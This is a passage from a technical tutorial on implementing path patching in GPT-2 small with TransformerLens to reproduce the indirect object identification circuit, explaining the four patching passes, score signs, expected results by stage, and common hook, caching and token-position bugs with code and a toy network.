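        q = q.clone()                                       # (batch, pos, 12, 64)
        for l, h in receivers:
            if l == layer:
                q[:, -1, h, :] = rec[Q[l]][:, -1, h, :]     # END only
        return q

    edits = [(Q[l], partial(overwrite, layer=l)) for l in layers]
    logits, _ = run(orig_tokens, edits)                     # pass D
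    return score(logits)

name_movers = [(9, 6), (9, 9), (10, 0)]
query_scores = torch.tensor(
    [[score_to_queries((l, h), name_movers) for h in range(12)]
     for l in range(10)])
```

The recorded tensor holds the queries of all twelve heads in a layer, but pass D copies only those of the chosen receivers. Pass D does not patch `hook_z`, so the sender produces its original output, and the output of every head after the receivers can change in response to the patched queries.

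To test values or keys instead, a student replaces `hook_q` with `hook_v` or `hook_k` and changes the position. The S2 and S1+1 positions need a separate index for each prompt.

`pass_c_hooks` patches the sender at every position, although Wang and colleagues specify one position for each experiment. The result is the same as long as the code restricts the receiver's position, because all heads are frozen in pass C and information can't move between positions. The query recorded at END therefore depends only on the sender's output at END.

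The weight processing in `enable_compatibility_mode` should not affect the scores either, since every pass uses the same loaded model.

### Which senders can reach which receiver

A head can affect only what the model computes after it. All twelve heads in a layer read the same residual stream before any of them writes to it, so a head can't affect another head in its own layer. It can affect the queries, keys and values of every head in later layers, as well as the final residual stream.

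Heads 9.6 and 9.9 can receive from the 108 heads in layers 0 to 8. Head 10.0 can also receive from the 12 heads in layer 9, including 9.6 and 9.9. The experiment on all three Name Movers therefore has 120 possible senders. The scores for the 12 senders in layer 9 reflect only the query of 10.0. The loop above stops after ten layers because senders in layers 10 and 11 would score zero.

Passes A and B don't depend on the sender, so an experiment needs them only once:

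| Receivers | Possible senders | Passes per sender | Total with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | 144 | 1 | 2 + 144 = 146 |
| Queries of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 | 120 | 2 | 2 + 2 × 120 = 242 |
| Values of 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 | 96 | 2 | 2 + 2 × 96 = 194 |
| Keys of 5.5 and 6.9 | 72 | 2 | 2 + 2 × 72 = 146 |

One pass here means one run over the whole batch of prompts. A student who does all four experiments and keeps the two caches needs 722 passes. Pass C depends on the sender but not on the receivers, so a single pass C for each of the 144 heads could record the queries, values and keys for every experiment. That reduces the total to 434, including 288 runs of pass D. For a model this small, the saving is rarely worth the more complicated code.

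Testing every connection separately would take far more runs. There are 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and the later head in each pair has three inputs, so pass D alone would need 28,512 runs. Wang and colleagues avoid this by working backwards from the logits. At each stage, they test only the inputs of the heads they identified in the previous stage.

### The score and its sign

Wang and colleagues plot the change in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value:

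```
score = 100 × (patched − original) / original
```

Here `patched` is the mean logit difference in pass D and `original` is the mean in pass B. If the original mean is 3.56 and a patch lowers it to 2.85, the score is −20%. As with the unscaled effects, a negative score means the path was helping the model. The paths from the Negative Name Movers have positive scores.

The code averages the logit differences over all prompts before dividing. Averaging per-prompt percentages instead would give great weight to the few prompts on which the model gives the two names nearly equal logits, because the divisor is close to zero. The percentage would also have the wrong sign on the 0.7% of prompts where GPT-2 small gives the wrong name the higher logit.

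Some code instead divides by the gap between the mean logit difference on the original prompts and the mean on the ABC prompts, both measured using the original two names. Neither name appears in the ABC prompt, so the ABC mean should be close to zero and the two scales nearly the same. With altered prompts that flip the correct answer, the gap is about twice as large, so the percentages are about half the size.

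Wang and colleagues average over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Practice code often uses fewer, and *attribution_path_patch.py*, a set-up script for this task, generates 25. Going from 25 pairs to 200 shrinks the random error by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. The largest effects should be visible with either number, but a 2% effect may not be.

### The published results, stage by stage

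A correct implementation should identify the same heads, with the same signs, as Wang and colleagues did:

| Stage | Sender's position | Receivers | Heads that lower the logit difference when patched | Heads that raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | END | Final residual stream at END | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| 2 | END | Queries of the Name Movers at END | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | none named |
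| 3 | S2 | Values of the S-Inhibition heads at S2 | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 | none named |
| 4 | S1+1 | Keys of the Induction heads at S1+1 | 2.2, 4.11 | none named |

The scores are published as plots, so a student can compare the pattern and approximate sizes but not the exact values. Small differences are likely anyway, because the names, places and objects in the prompts are chosen at random.

**Stage 1** should show strong effects from a few heads in the last layers and little elsewhere. This result shows only that these heads affect the choice between the names, and Wang and colleagues tested separately whether the heads copy names. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, passed it through the head's value and output matrices as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result to logits. For all three Name Movers, the name was among the top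 five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. With the sign of the matrices reversed, the Negative Name Movers reached 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. This test doesn't use path patching, so an error in the patching code can't affect it.

**Stage 2** should show four heads in layers 7 and 8. Their attention from END to S2 averages 0.51. They rarely attend to S1, yet their output carries information about S1's position, so some earlier head must have moved that information to S2. Wang and colleagues therefore expected the four heads' values to matter most at the next stage.

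**Stage 3** confirmed this. Attention from S2 separates the four heads it identified into Duplicate Token heads (0.1 and 3.0) and Induction heads (5.5 and 6.9). To check that these heads are the source of the position signal, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which that signal was altered. This caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that they saw when they altered the S-Inhibition heads in the same way. Outputs from sentences with a different subject in the same position caused less than 8% of that drop. These heads therefore seem to supply the position of the repeated name but not its identity.

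**Stage 4** identifies the heads that let the Induction heads attend to S1+1. An Induction head at "John" attends to an earlier position whose key indicates that the preceding token was "John", so a head in an earlier layer must have written that information at S1+1. Patching found heads 2.2 and 4.11.

Wang and colleagues also tested the heads from stages 3 and 4 on repeated sequences of 100 random tokens, measuring where each head attended. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 scored highest for attending to the previous token. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attending to the token after that copy. These results make it less likely that the heads' roles are an artefact of the sentence templates.

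Wang and colleagues found no significant effect through the queries of the S-Inhibition heads or of the Induction heads at S2. These null results are worth reproducing too, because code that reports large effects there is probably letting the sender's change through by another route.

Patching the keys of the S-Inhibition heads at S2 is a harder case. It identified three more helpful heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, but their attention patterns are less distinct. Head 5.8, for example, gives S1+1 less than 0.1 of its attention. The appendix also reports a reversed effect for heads 0.1 and 3.0. Its text refers to the values there, but the experiment is on the keys, so the likely meaning is that these two heads help through the values and hurt through the keys. A student who patches keys and values together would see only the net effect.

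The four stages in the table identify 15 of the circuit's 26 heads. The experiment on the S-Inhibition keys adds three, and the knockout experiment adds the other eight, the Backup Name Movers. A student who finds only 15 heads after four stages has not necessarily made a mistake.

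## Freezing the other heads, and the cache and hook errors that undo it

The value recorded in pass C reflects a direct connection only if every head except the sender keeps its output from the unedited original prompt. The experimenter therefore freezes the other 143 heads in that pass, including the receiver heads.

In pass D, the experimenter overwrites the receivers and freezes nothing, because the change may have to pass through later heads to reach the logits. For example, Wang and colleagues note that the Name Movers mediate the effect of the S-Inhibition heads' values. If a student also froze all the heads in pass D, this would fix the outputs of the receivers' own heads, and every sender would score exactly zero.

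### A network with five routes

A small network shows what each mistake does to the score. It has a sender `h`, a head `p` in between, an MLP `m`, a receiver `r` and an output `y`:

```
p = h
m = 0.5 * (h + p)
r = h + p + m
y = r + h
```

On the original prompt `h` is 2, which makes `p` 2, `m` 2, `r` 6 and `y` 8. On the ABC prompt `h` is 0 and so is everything else. Five routes lead from `h` to `y`. The network only adds and scales, so each route accounts for a fixed part of the drop from 8 to 0:

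```
h -> y                    -2
h -> r -> y               -2
h -> m -> r -> y          -1
h -> p -> r -> y          -2
h -> p -> m -> r -> y     -1
```

Wang and colleagues' direct paths from `h` to `r` may pass through MLPs but not through other heads. The effect of `h` on `y` through `r` should therefore include only `h -> r -> y` and `h -> m -> r -> y`, which gives −3. This code obtains the same number with the four passes:

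```python
def forward(h, p=None, m=None, r=None):
    # an argument fixes that component's output; None recomputes it
    p = h if p is None else p
    m = 0.5 * (h + p) if m is None else m
    r_computed = h + p + m
    r_output = r_computed if r is None else r
    return r_computed, r_output + h

h_abc = 0                               # pass A
_, base = forward(2)                    # pass B: y = 8
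r_new, _ = forward(h_abc, p=2, r=6)     # pass C: r computes 3, outputs 6
_, y = forward(2, r=r_new)              # pass D: y = 5
print(y - base)                         # -3.0
```

Small changes to the last three calls produce all the other answers:

| What the code does | r recorded in pass C | h in the last pass | y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the algorithm | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Freezes the MLP as well | 4 | 2 | 6 | −2 |
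| Leaves p unfrozen | 0 | 2 | 2 | −6 |
| Leaves the sender patched in pass D | 3 | 0 | 3 | −5 |
| Runs plain activation patching | none | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Records r after overwriting it | 6 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Swaps the original and ABC runs throughout | 3 | 0 | 3 | +3 |

The last row has a baseline of 0 instead of 8, because the unedited run is now the one on the ABC prompt.

Some of these numbers are correct measurements of other effects. Activation patching gives the total effect, −8. Leaving `p` unfrozen gives −6, the effect of `h` through `r` by every route, including those through other heads. This is the mediated effect with `r` as the mediator, and it is an error only if a student presents it as a direct connection. Freezing the MLP gives −2, the correct result for edge patching.

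Swapping the runs is also a valid experiment if the student does it on purpose. It starts from the ABC prompt and measures how much the original value of `h` restores through `r`. TransformerLens defines activation patching in this direction.

Leaving the sender patched in pass D adds the −2 from `h -> y` to the intended −3 in this network. In GPT-2 small, it would also add the sender's effects through every head that pass D recomputes. Recording the receiver after overwriting it makes pass D identical to the unedited run, and a student could mistake the resulting 0 for evidence that the connection doesn't exist.

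### Freezing or recomputing the MLPs

Recomputing the MLPs includes routes through them in the connection between two heads, which makes sense if MLPs only process the heads' outputs.

To exclude those routes, the student adds hooks that freeze the MLPs in pass C:

```python
M = [f"blocks.{l}.hook_mlp_out" for l in range(12)]
_, orig_mlp = run(orig_tokens, record=M)
freeze_mlps = [(n, lambda x, hook, v=orig_mlp[n]: v.clone()) for n in M]

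hooks = pass_c_hooks(sender)                  # MLPs recompute: path patching
hooks = pass_c_hooks(sender) + freeze_mlps    # MLPs frozen: edge patching
```

With every other component frozen, the residual stream at the receiver is the original stream with one term replaced. The subtraction formula for edge patching makes the same change. Both versions still recompute the LayerNorm in front of the receiver.

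Comparing the two scores shows how much of a connection depends on MLPs. In the small network the difference is −1, the contribution of `h -> m -> r -> y`. In GPT-2 small the MLPs are nonlinear and their response to the sender depends on what the other heads have written, so the difference is not a separate contribution in the same way. A student can still use it to see whether the choice of score matters for a given sender. Both scores are useful, but a student should not mix them in one diagram or compare an edge patching score with Wang and colleagues' plots without noting that the two scores measure different things.

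A student can also freeze the MLPs by accident. TransformerLens accepts a function in place of a hook's name and attaches the hook wherever the function returns true, according to its *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module* documentation. In the library's native naming scheme, many kinds of activation have names ending in `hook_out`, including the queries and the residual stream after each layer. If a freezing hook matched every such name, it would reset the whole stream after every layer, and no sender in an earlier layer could affect anything. Using an explicit list of names, like `Z` in the code above, avoids this.

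### Receivers in several layers

Leaving the receivers' heads unfrozen causes no error when all the receivers are in one layer, but it can with the Name Movers, which are in two layers, because 10.0 can read what 9.6 and 9.9 write. Students may make this mistake because the point of pass C is to let the receivers respond to the sender.

The small network shows the size of the error when `p` and `r` are both receivers. In a correct pass C, `p` computes 0 but is frozen to output 2, so `r` computes 3. Pass D then sets `p` to 0 and `r` to 3, which makes `y` 5, an effect of −3. If the student leaves `p` unfrozen because it is a receiver, its 0 reaches `r`, which then computes 0. The effect becomes −6, and the extra −3 comes from the indirect routes through `p`.

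Freezing the receivers' heads can also make a joint score smaller in magnitude than the sum of the separate scores, even in a network that only adds. The effect is −3 with `p` as the only receiver and −3 with `r` as the only receiver. With both, it is still −3, because pass D fixes `r` at the value it had while `p` was frozen, and `p` can affect `y` only through `r`.

Wang and colleagues say they used activation patching to study what the S-Inhibition heads transmit because path patching ignores interactions between heads of the same class.

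### What an in-place edit does

Several common coding errors depend on what happens when a hook changes a tensor without returning it. According to some informal advice, TransformerLens ignores such an edit and the rest of the model runs on the old values. The library's guide to hooks seems to support this, since it tells users to return None to leave the activation unchanged.

If a hook edits a tensor in place and then returns None, the edit remains, and the next operation receives the same tensor with its changed values. Returning None only means that the hook supplies no replacement tensor. According to the guide, a hook point is an identity module, which passes its input through, and the hooks are PyTorch's. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, a hook can return either None or a modified output, and a returned value replaces the output.

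A few lines of PyTorch confirm this:

```python
point = torch.nn.Identity()

def edit(module, inputs, output):
    output[:] = 0                  # changes the tensor, returns None

point.register_forward_hook(edit)
x = torch.ones(3)
print(point(x))                    # tensor([0., 0., 0.])
print(x)                           # tensor([0., 0., 0.])
```

The edit takes effect without a return. It also changes `x`, because an identity module's input and output are the same tensor.

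Older documentation helps explain the confusion. An earlier edition of the PyTorch page warned that editing a module's input in place doesn't affect its forward computation, because the hook runs after that computation has finished. The warning doesn't cover what later modules receive. The rules for outputs have also changed. A question on PyTorch's forum, *Why not modify forward hook output?*, quotes documentation that told users not to modify the output. In another thread, *Modify output forward hooks*, a user points out that the version 1.1.0 documentation allowed it, while the source code quoted there raised an error if a hook returned anything.

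It is still better to return the tensor, and the guide calls editing in place and then returning the common pattern. If the hook receives a reshaped copy, an edit without a return changes only that copy. The safest version clones the activation, edits the clone and returns it. This works whether the hook receives the original tensor or a copy, and it leaves any other variable that refers to the original unchanged.

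### Rebinding a variable without returning it

The error that does have no effect looks almost the same as an in-place edit:

```python
def freeze(z, hook):
    z = orig[name]                 # wrong: z now names another tensor

def freeze(z, hook):
    return orig[name].clone()      # right
```

The assignment `z = ...` changes what the local name `z` refers to but doesn't change the model's tensor. The function then returns None, so the model keeps the activation it had. Writing `z[:] = orig[name]` instead copies the cached numbers into the model's tensor.

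The symptom depends on which hook fails. If the freezing hooks fail while the sender's hook works, pass C becomes activation patching up to the receiver, and the small network gives −6 instead of −3. The scores still vary between heads and may look reasonable. If the sender's hook fails, nothing changes in pass C and every sender scores 0. This is easier to notice, because some senders should have large effects.

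### Editing a tensor that shares memory with the cache

Pass C needs a tensor that matches the original cache except at the sender. A student can build it with one line too few:

```python
new = orig[name]                   # wrong: a second name for the cached tensor
new = orig[name].clone()           # right: a separate copy
heads(new)[:, :, head, :] = heads(abc[name])[:, :, head, :]
```

Without the clone, the last line writes the sender's ABC output into the original cache, where it remains. When the student tests the next sender, the code freezes the previous one at its ABC value instead of its original value. By the end of a loop over all heads, almost the entire cache comes from the ABC prompt.

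In the small network, `p` can also act as a sender to `r`, and its correct score is −3, the same as for `h`. If the student tests `h` first with the faulty code, `h` correctly scores −3, but the cache now contains 0 for `h`. The test of `p` then runs with both heads at 0, so `r` computes 0 and `p` scores −6. Testing `p` first swaps the two scores, so the result depends on the order of the loop.

In GPT-2 small, a loop that measures each head's direct effect on the logits would give normal-looking scores through the early layers. Once it had tested head 9.6, every later score would also include the effect of losing 9.6, then of losing 9.9 as well, and so on. Heads that do nothing would appear important because they come late in the loop. Cloning removes the cause of this error, which reloading the cache before each run would only hide.

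A student can create the same bug by combining two patterns from the guide to hooks. The guide's activation patching example returns the cached tensor itself, which is safe there because nothing modifies the tensor afterwards. Its head ablation example modifies its input tensor in place. If one hook returns the cached tensor and a second hook at the same point modifies that tensor in place, the second hook changes the cache.

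The hook in *The IOI circuit & activation patching*, a set of notes on the exercises in the ARENA course, copies a slice of the cache into the running model's activation and returns that activation. This is the safer direction to copy because the assignment only reads from the cache.

A similar problem occurs in recording if a hook saves a reference to an activation and another hook edits that activation in place, because the saved value changes too. `run` avoids this with `x.clone()`. The TransformerLens documentation describes the cache returned by the library's own `run_with_cache` but does not guarantee that the stored tensors are independent copies, so code that edits them should clone them first.

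### Hooks left attached between runs

A hook added by hand stays on the model until something removes it:

```python
model.blocks[5].attn.hook_z.add_hook(patch_sender)         # wrong here: persists
logits = model(orig_tokens)

logits = model.run_with_hooks(                             # right: temporary
    orig_tokens, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.attn.hook_z", patch_sender)])
```

The library's documentation calls this the main hazard of PyTorch hooks. It describes a student who fixes a mistake in a hook and adds the new version without removing the broken one, so both run. In a notebook this can continue through many cells, because redefining a function under the same name doesn't detach the old one.

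If the hook that patches the sender remains during pass D, the small network gives −5 instead of −3. If all the hooks from pass C remain in GPT-2 small, they also freeze the Name Movers' outputs, so overwriting the queries has no effect. The sender's patch is still active, so only its direct effect on the logits remains. The experiment on the Name Movers' queries would then repeat the stage 1 scores for layers 0 to 9. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 would stand out instead of the S-Inhibition heads, and the student might conclude that the Name Movers mostly influence one another.

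A leftover hook can also corrupt the baseline. If the student reruns pass B with a patch still attached, the "original" cache comes from an edited run. The later passes may give consistent results even though every effect is measured against the wrong baseline.

`run_with_hooks` removes its hooks at the end by default. The setting that controls this, `reset_hooks_end`, exists mainly for experiments with gradients, where hooks must stay in place until the backward pass finishes. Path patching as described here needs no gradients, so `reset_hooks_end` should stay on.

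The documentation is less clear about hooks that a student added by hand before calling `run_with_hooks`. One passage says that the function removes all hooks when it finishes. The guide, however, warns that hooks added separately do not clear themselves, so it is safer to remove them explicitly:

```python
model.remove_all_hook_fns()                            # temporary hooks
model.remove_all_hook_fns(including_permanent=True)    # permanent ones as well
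```

The second form matters only if somebody added a hook with `is_permanent=True`. A student who no longer knows which hooks are attached can also reload the model and rebuild both caches.

### Hooks that fire in the wrong order

When several hooks share a point, TransformerLens runs them in the order of registration. Suppose one hook patches the sender and a second one freezes its whole layer:

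```python
edits = [(name, patch_sender), (name, freeze_layer)]    # wrong
edits = [(name, freeze_layer), (name, patch_sender)]    # right
```

If the freezing hook runs after the patching hook, it restores the sender's original output. Pass C is then the same as the unedited run, and every sender scores 0. The `prepend=True` option of `add_hook` can also cause this, because it puts a new hook ahead of those already registered. Registration order doesn't matter for hooks in different layers, because the model runs the layers in a fixed order. `pass_c_hooks` avoids the problem by using one hook per layer, which returns a tensor with both changes made.

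Recording hooks have to come before editing hooks at the same point, so `run` places `saves` ahead of `edits`. In the opposite order, the program would record the overwritten value, which is the case that scores 0 in the table. The order doesn't affect the query experiments in pass C, because the code edits only `hook_z` there and records `hook_q`.

A student might instead call `run_with_cache` inside a `with model.hooks(...)` block. The block attaches the editing hooks first, so the cache contains the edited activations. This is fine for queries that no hook edits, but not for a head output that the block freezes.

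### Replacing a whole layer instead of one head

All twelve heads in a layer share one `hook_z` tensor, so a patch without an index for the head replaces all of them:

```python
new = abc[name].clone()            # wrong: all twelve heads from the ABC prompt

new = orig[name].clone()           # right: eleven frozen heads and the sender
heads(new)[:, :, head, :] = heads(abc[name])[:, :, head, :]
```

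With the wrong line, all twelve senders in a layer get the same score, so each row of a layer-by-head heatmap is uniform. The scores can still be plausible in size. In stage 1, the layer 9 score would combine the effects of heads 9.6 and 9.9, while in the layer 10 score, the helpful effect of 10.0 and the harmful effect of 10.7 would partly cancel. A student who plots only one value per layer would not see the repetition.

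The opposite error is to replace too little. The hook in *The IOI circuit & activation patching* uses the short index `[:, :, head]`. On a flat `hook_z`, this replaces only one number at each position, so most senders will seem to have almost no effect.

### Freezing attention patterns instead of head outputs

Freezing a head's attention pattern does not fix its output, because the values can still change:

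```python
freeze_at = f"blocks.{l}.attn.hook_pattern"    # wrong: fixes only the weights
freeze_at = f"blocks.{l}.attn.hook_z"          # right: fixes the weighted average
```

TransformerLens patches attention patterns with `get_act_patch_attn_head_pattern_all_pos` and head outputs with `get_act_patch_attn_head_out_all_pos`, which replaces `z`. The word "attention" in a hook or function name can make the two look interchangeable.

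Suppose `p` in the small network is an attention weight of 1 multiplied by a value equal to `h`. If the student freezes only the weight, the value still falls from 2 to 0. Then `p` also falls to 0, and the score is −6, the same as if the student had frozen nothing.

In GPT-2 small, stage 1 might look nearly correct, because the S-Inhibition heads act on the Name Movers mainly by changing their attention, and frozen attention patterns block that route. Stage 2 is more vulnerable because induction head 5.5 affects the S-Inhibition heads through their values, so its influence would still pass through them to the Name Movers' queries. A student would then wrongly draw a direct connection from 5.5 to the Name Movers. Matching the published stage 1 results therefore doesn't guarantee that the freezing works.

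Freezing attention patterns is useful for a different question, which is how much of an effect requires heads to change where they attend. The result should then be labeled to show that only the patterns were fixed.

### Swapping the original and ABC caches

Most bugs in these exercises are swapped variables, according to *The IOI circuit & activation patching*, which recommends strict names such as `clean_cache` and `corrupted_cache`. Names that identify the prompt, like `orig` and `abc`, are less ambiguous, since they fit either direction of patching:

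```python
new = abc[name].clone()                                        # wrong
heads(new)[:, :, head, :] = heads(orig[name])[:, :, head, :]

new = orig[name].clone()                                       # right
heads(new)[:, :, head, :] = heads(abc[name])[:, :, head, :]
```

The effect of +3 in the table assumes that the student also swaps the prompts and the baseline, which happens if they exchange `orig_tokens` and `abc_tokens` at the start. In GPT-2 small, this would also distort the scale of the scores, because `score` would divide by the near-zero logit difference of the ABC prompts. Small changes could then become enormous percentages with either sign.

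If the student swaps only the caches in pass C, as in the wrong lines above, pass D still runs on the original prompt with the original baseline. This error doesn't change the result in the small network. In pass C, `h` is 2 and `p` is 0, so `m` is 1 and `r` is 3, as in the correct version. The effect is again −3, but only because `h` and `p` have equal weight in `r`.

This error would produce a recognisable pattern in GPT-2 small. When every head except the sender is set to its ABC value, the Name Movers' queries at END are almost the same as on the ABC prompt, whichever sender the student chose. Nearly all senders would therefore show a similar large drop in the logit difference. The S-Inhibition heads would show smaller drops, because each keeps its original output when it is the sender.

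## Token positions of senders and receivers

A head produces a separate output at every token, so a patch needs a position as well as a head. Code that patches the right head at the wrong token can produce a blank heatmap or highlight heads that have no part in the connection. Counting from zero, the example sentence has 14 tokens:

```
0 When    1 Mary   2 and    3 John    4 went   5 to      6 the
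7 store   8 ,      9 John   10 gave   11 a     12 drink  13 to
```

The named positions are IO (1), S1 (3), S1+1 (4), S2 (9) and END (13). A start token at the front of the prompt raises each by one. According to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, the library adds this token by default when it tokenizes text, even for models trained without one, because attention heads tend to use position 0 as a resting place. According to a comment there, this setting causes most off-by-one position errors. The set-up script *attribution_path_patch.py* turns the setting off when it builds the prompts.

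Position indices can be counted with or without a start token, as long as the model's input matches. If a student uses the indices above but runs the model with a start token, index 9 is the comma and index 4 is the first "John". Stages 1 and 2 still look right if the code finds END with index −1. Stages 3 and 4 are nearly blank, because the S-Inhibition heads take little from the comma and the Induction heads attend to the token after "John". If the indices count a start token but the input lacks one, S2 lands on "gave" and END becomes 14, which is outside the sentence and raises an error.

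### Why one position is enough

In pass C, the sender's output is the only head output that changes. The MLPs and LayerNorms recompute, but each reads only the residual stream at its own position. So at any layer, the stream at a position can change only if the sender's output at that position changes.

The sender affects a receiver's query at END only through its output at END, so `pass_c_hooks` can patch the sender at every position.

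Receiver positions work differently because pass D freezes nothing. Suppose a head at END gives half its attention to S2 and half to IO, and its value at each position equals what the sender writes there. The sender writes 2 at both positions on the original prompt and 0 on the ABC prompt, so the head's original output is 2.

| Sender patched at | Receiver's values overwritten at | Output at END | Effect |
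|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | S2 | 1 | −1 |
| Everywhere | S2 | 1 | −1 |
| S2 | Everywhere | 1 | −1 |
| Everywhere | Everywhere | 0 | −2 |

Restricting either side isolates the effect through S2, while restricting neither adds the effect through IO. When the receivers are in two layers, such as the S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, the third row can differ slightly from the first two. This is because overwriting everywhere also holds the layer 8 values at later positions at their original level, whereas the layer 7 heads could otherwise change them in pass D. Restricting the receiver is the simpler rule.

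The same argument explains some scores of exactly zero. If the sender changes only at S1+1 and the receiver is a value at S2, the score must be 0 whichever heads the student chose. Information may still move from S1+1 to S2, but only through another head.

### Queries at END, values at S2 and keys at S1+1

A head's query is computed at the position where the head writes, and its keys and values are computed at the positions it attends to. The position to patch therefore depends on whether the experiment targets the head's query, keys or values.

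The Name Movers write the answer at END, so their relevant queries are at that position. If the student overwrites their queries at every position, the Name Movers' outputs at earlier tokens also change, and later heads at END can read those outputs. Only layers 10 and 11 come after heads 9.6 and 9.9, and only layer 11 after 10.0, so this error has few routes to END.

The S-Inhibition heads write at END but collect their information from the values at S2, where about half their attention goes. Overwriting their values at every position also changes what they read elsewhere, so senders that affect their values at IO or at END itself would appear in the stage 3 heatmap. If the student overwrites the values only at END, the heatmap misses the Duplicate Token and Induction heads' contribution at S2.

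The Induction heads write at S2 and attend to S1+1 by matching its key, which depends on the Previous Token heads. If a student patches the key at S1 instead of S1+1, Previous Token heads 2.2 and 4.11 largely disappear from the heatmap.

In a batch with several templates, these positions differ between prompts. The code can find them from the token IDs:

```python
rows = torch.arange(len(orig_tokens))
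is_s = (orig_tokens == s_ids[:, None]).int()

s1  = is_s.argmax(dim=1)                                # first mention
s2  = is_s.shape[1] - 1 - is_s.flip(1).argmax(dim=1)    # second mention
end = lengths - 1       # lengths: tokens in each prompt, without padding
```

Using these tensors invites another silent bug. Here `v` is the running model's value tensor and `new_v` is the one from pass C:

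```python
v[:, s2, h, :] = new_v[:, s2, h, :]          # wrong
v[rows, s2, h, :] = new_v[rows, s2, h, :]    # right
```

The first line overwrites every position that appears in `s2`, in every prompt. If the position of S2 ranges from 9 to 14 across the batch, each prompt receives up to six patches instead of one. The shapes match, so PyTorch raises no error. `pass_c_hooks` patches the sender at every position, so the extra patches also change the score.

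### Index −1 in a right-padded batch

Wang and colleagues list their 15 templates in full. The templates are 14 to 20 tokens long, counting one token for each word and punctuation mark. A tensor needs rows of equal length, so a program that puts all the templates in one batch adds padding tokens to the shorter prompts. TransformerLens' *HookedTransformer* pads on the right by default.

Index −1 is then END only in the longest prompts, which have 20 tokens and come from just one of the 15 templates, the one in which two people "were thinking about going to" a place. For the other 14 templates, `logits[:, -1]` gives the prediction after a padding token. If the logit difference at those positions averaged zero, the mean logit difference would fall from 3.56 to about 0.24.

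The heatmap could still look right, because `score` divides by the baseline and the padding dilutes the patched and original means equally, leaving the percentages about the same. But they now depend on about 13 of the 200 prompts, plus noise from the padding positions. The error is easier to notice from the low baseline than from the heatmap.

If a student corrects only the metric, the code reads the logits at the true END but still overwrites the queries at −1, so the patch reaches END in only one template. A score of −15% would then shrink to about −1%, and the stage 2 heatmap would look almost empty.

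Both the metric and the patch need the END position for each prompt, as in `logits[rows, end]`. Counting non-padding tokens is a risky way to find the lengths. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, lists no default padding token, so programs often reuse the end-of-text token. GPT-2 also uses that token as its start token, so a simple count would leave out the start token and make END one too small. The mask function in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utilities.tokenize_utils module* treats only the unbroken run of these tokens at the padded end as padding. Other options are to tokenize each prompt separately and record its length, or to avoid padding by using one template per batch.

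### One fixed index for all templates

A student may label the positions in one sentence and use the same indices for the whole dataset. END is at index 13 in only two of the 15 templates, and S2 is at index 9 in only one. In the other templates, index 13 can be the object, a full stop or S2. In "John decided to give a drink to", index 13 can be the first "to", so checking that the token is "to" would not reveal the mistake.

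If the code also reads the logits at index 13, the baseline falls and the stage 1 heatmap mixes the heads' real effects at END with their effects at other words. If only the patch uses the wrong index, the correct heads still appear, but their effects are a fraction of the normal size. The effects would be faintest in stage 3, since a fixed S2 index of 9 is right for about one prompt in 15.

### Left padding with uncorrected positions

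Padding on the left puts END at −1 in every row, but it also shifts the words to later positions, and GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position. Hugging Face therefore recommends padding on the right. In an example from the forum thread *Batch generation with GPT2*, three tokens follow two padding tokens. The three tokens should have positions 0, 1 and 2, but without a correction they have 2, 3 and 4. The library's `generate()` function makes the correction, but a user in the thread points out that the model's ordinary forward pass, which path patching uses, did not.

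An attention mask hides the padding from the other tokens but doesn't move the words back. wangkuiyi, in *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, put four padding tokens before "Hello, my dog is cute" and masked them. The model had continued the sentence with a remark about a puppy, but now repeated "hello". A reply attributed the change to the position numbers. With Hugging Face's model, a student can pass them explicitly:

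```python
position_ids = (attention_mask.cumsum(dim=1) - 1).clamp(min=0)
```

The effect on this circuit may be much smaller than the dog example suggests. Wang and colleagues patched in the S-Inhibition heads' outputs from sentences with longer openings, keeping the distance between S1 and S2 the same. The logit difference changed only from 3.56 to 3.57, which suggests that these heads use relative positions. If the original and ABC prompts have the same padding, the heatmap may show the right heads with somewhat different scores. But the longer openings were real words, so the experiment doesn't show that padding is harmless. Comparing the logits at END for the same prompts with and without padding would show whether it is.

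### Names of two tokens

If an ABC prompt has a two-token name in the opening clause, every later token moves one position to the right. S2 in the original prompt then lines up with the comma in the ABC prompt, and END lines up with "drink".

When the two prompts differ in length, an unpadded batch raises an error, but padding hides the mismatch. The patch then replaces a head's output at a name with its output at a comma, which removes information about repetition and also the information that the position holds a name. Patching heads that carry only grammatical information could therefore lower the logit difference, and the heatmap would show more heads with moderate effects. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes more generally that the two prompts must match in length and tokenization, or the difference between their activations includes incidental noise.

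Spaces matter too. GPT-2's tokenizer treats the space before a word as part of the token, so the same word has a different ID at the very start of a text. In Hugging Face's example, "Hello" is 15496 without a space and 18435 with one. None of the 15 templates begins with a name. A student who writes "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" gives the two mentions of John different IDs, and the search above finds only the second, so `s1` and `s2` come out equal. This line checks a name as it appears inside a sentence:

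```python
assert model.to_tokens(" " + name, prepend_bos=False).shape[1] == 1
```

### An ABC prompt from another template

Equal length does not guarantee that two prompts line up. These two openings both belong to 15-token templates:

```
Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to
Then, John and Mary had a long argument, and afterwards John said to
```

Index 10 is S2 in the first sentence and "and" in the second. A student who shuffles the ABC prompts separately from the originals will produce such pairs without an error message. The results of stages 1 and 2 may still be fairly accurate, because every template ends in "to". The results of stages 3 and 4 would mix effects of repetition with effects of grammar, and their heatmaps would be more diffuse.

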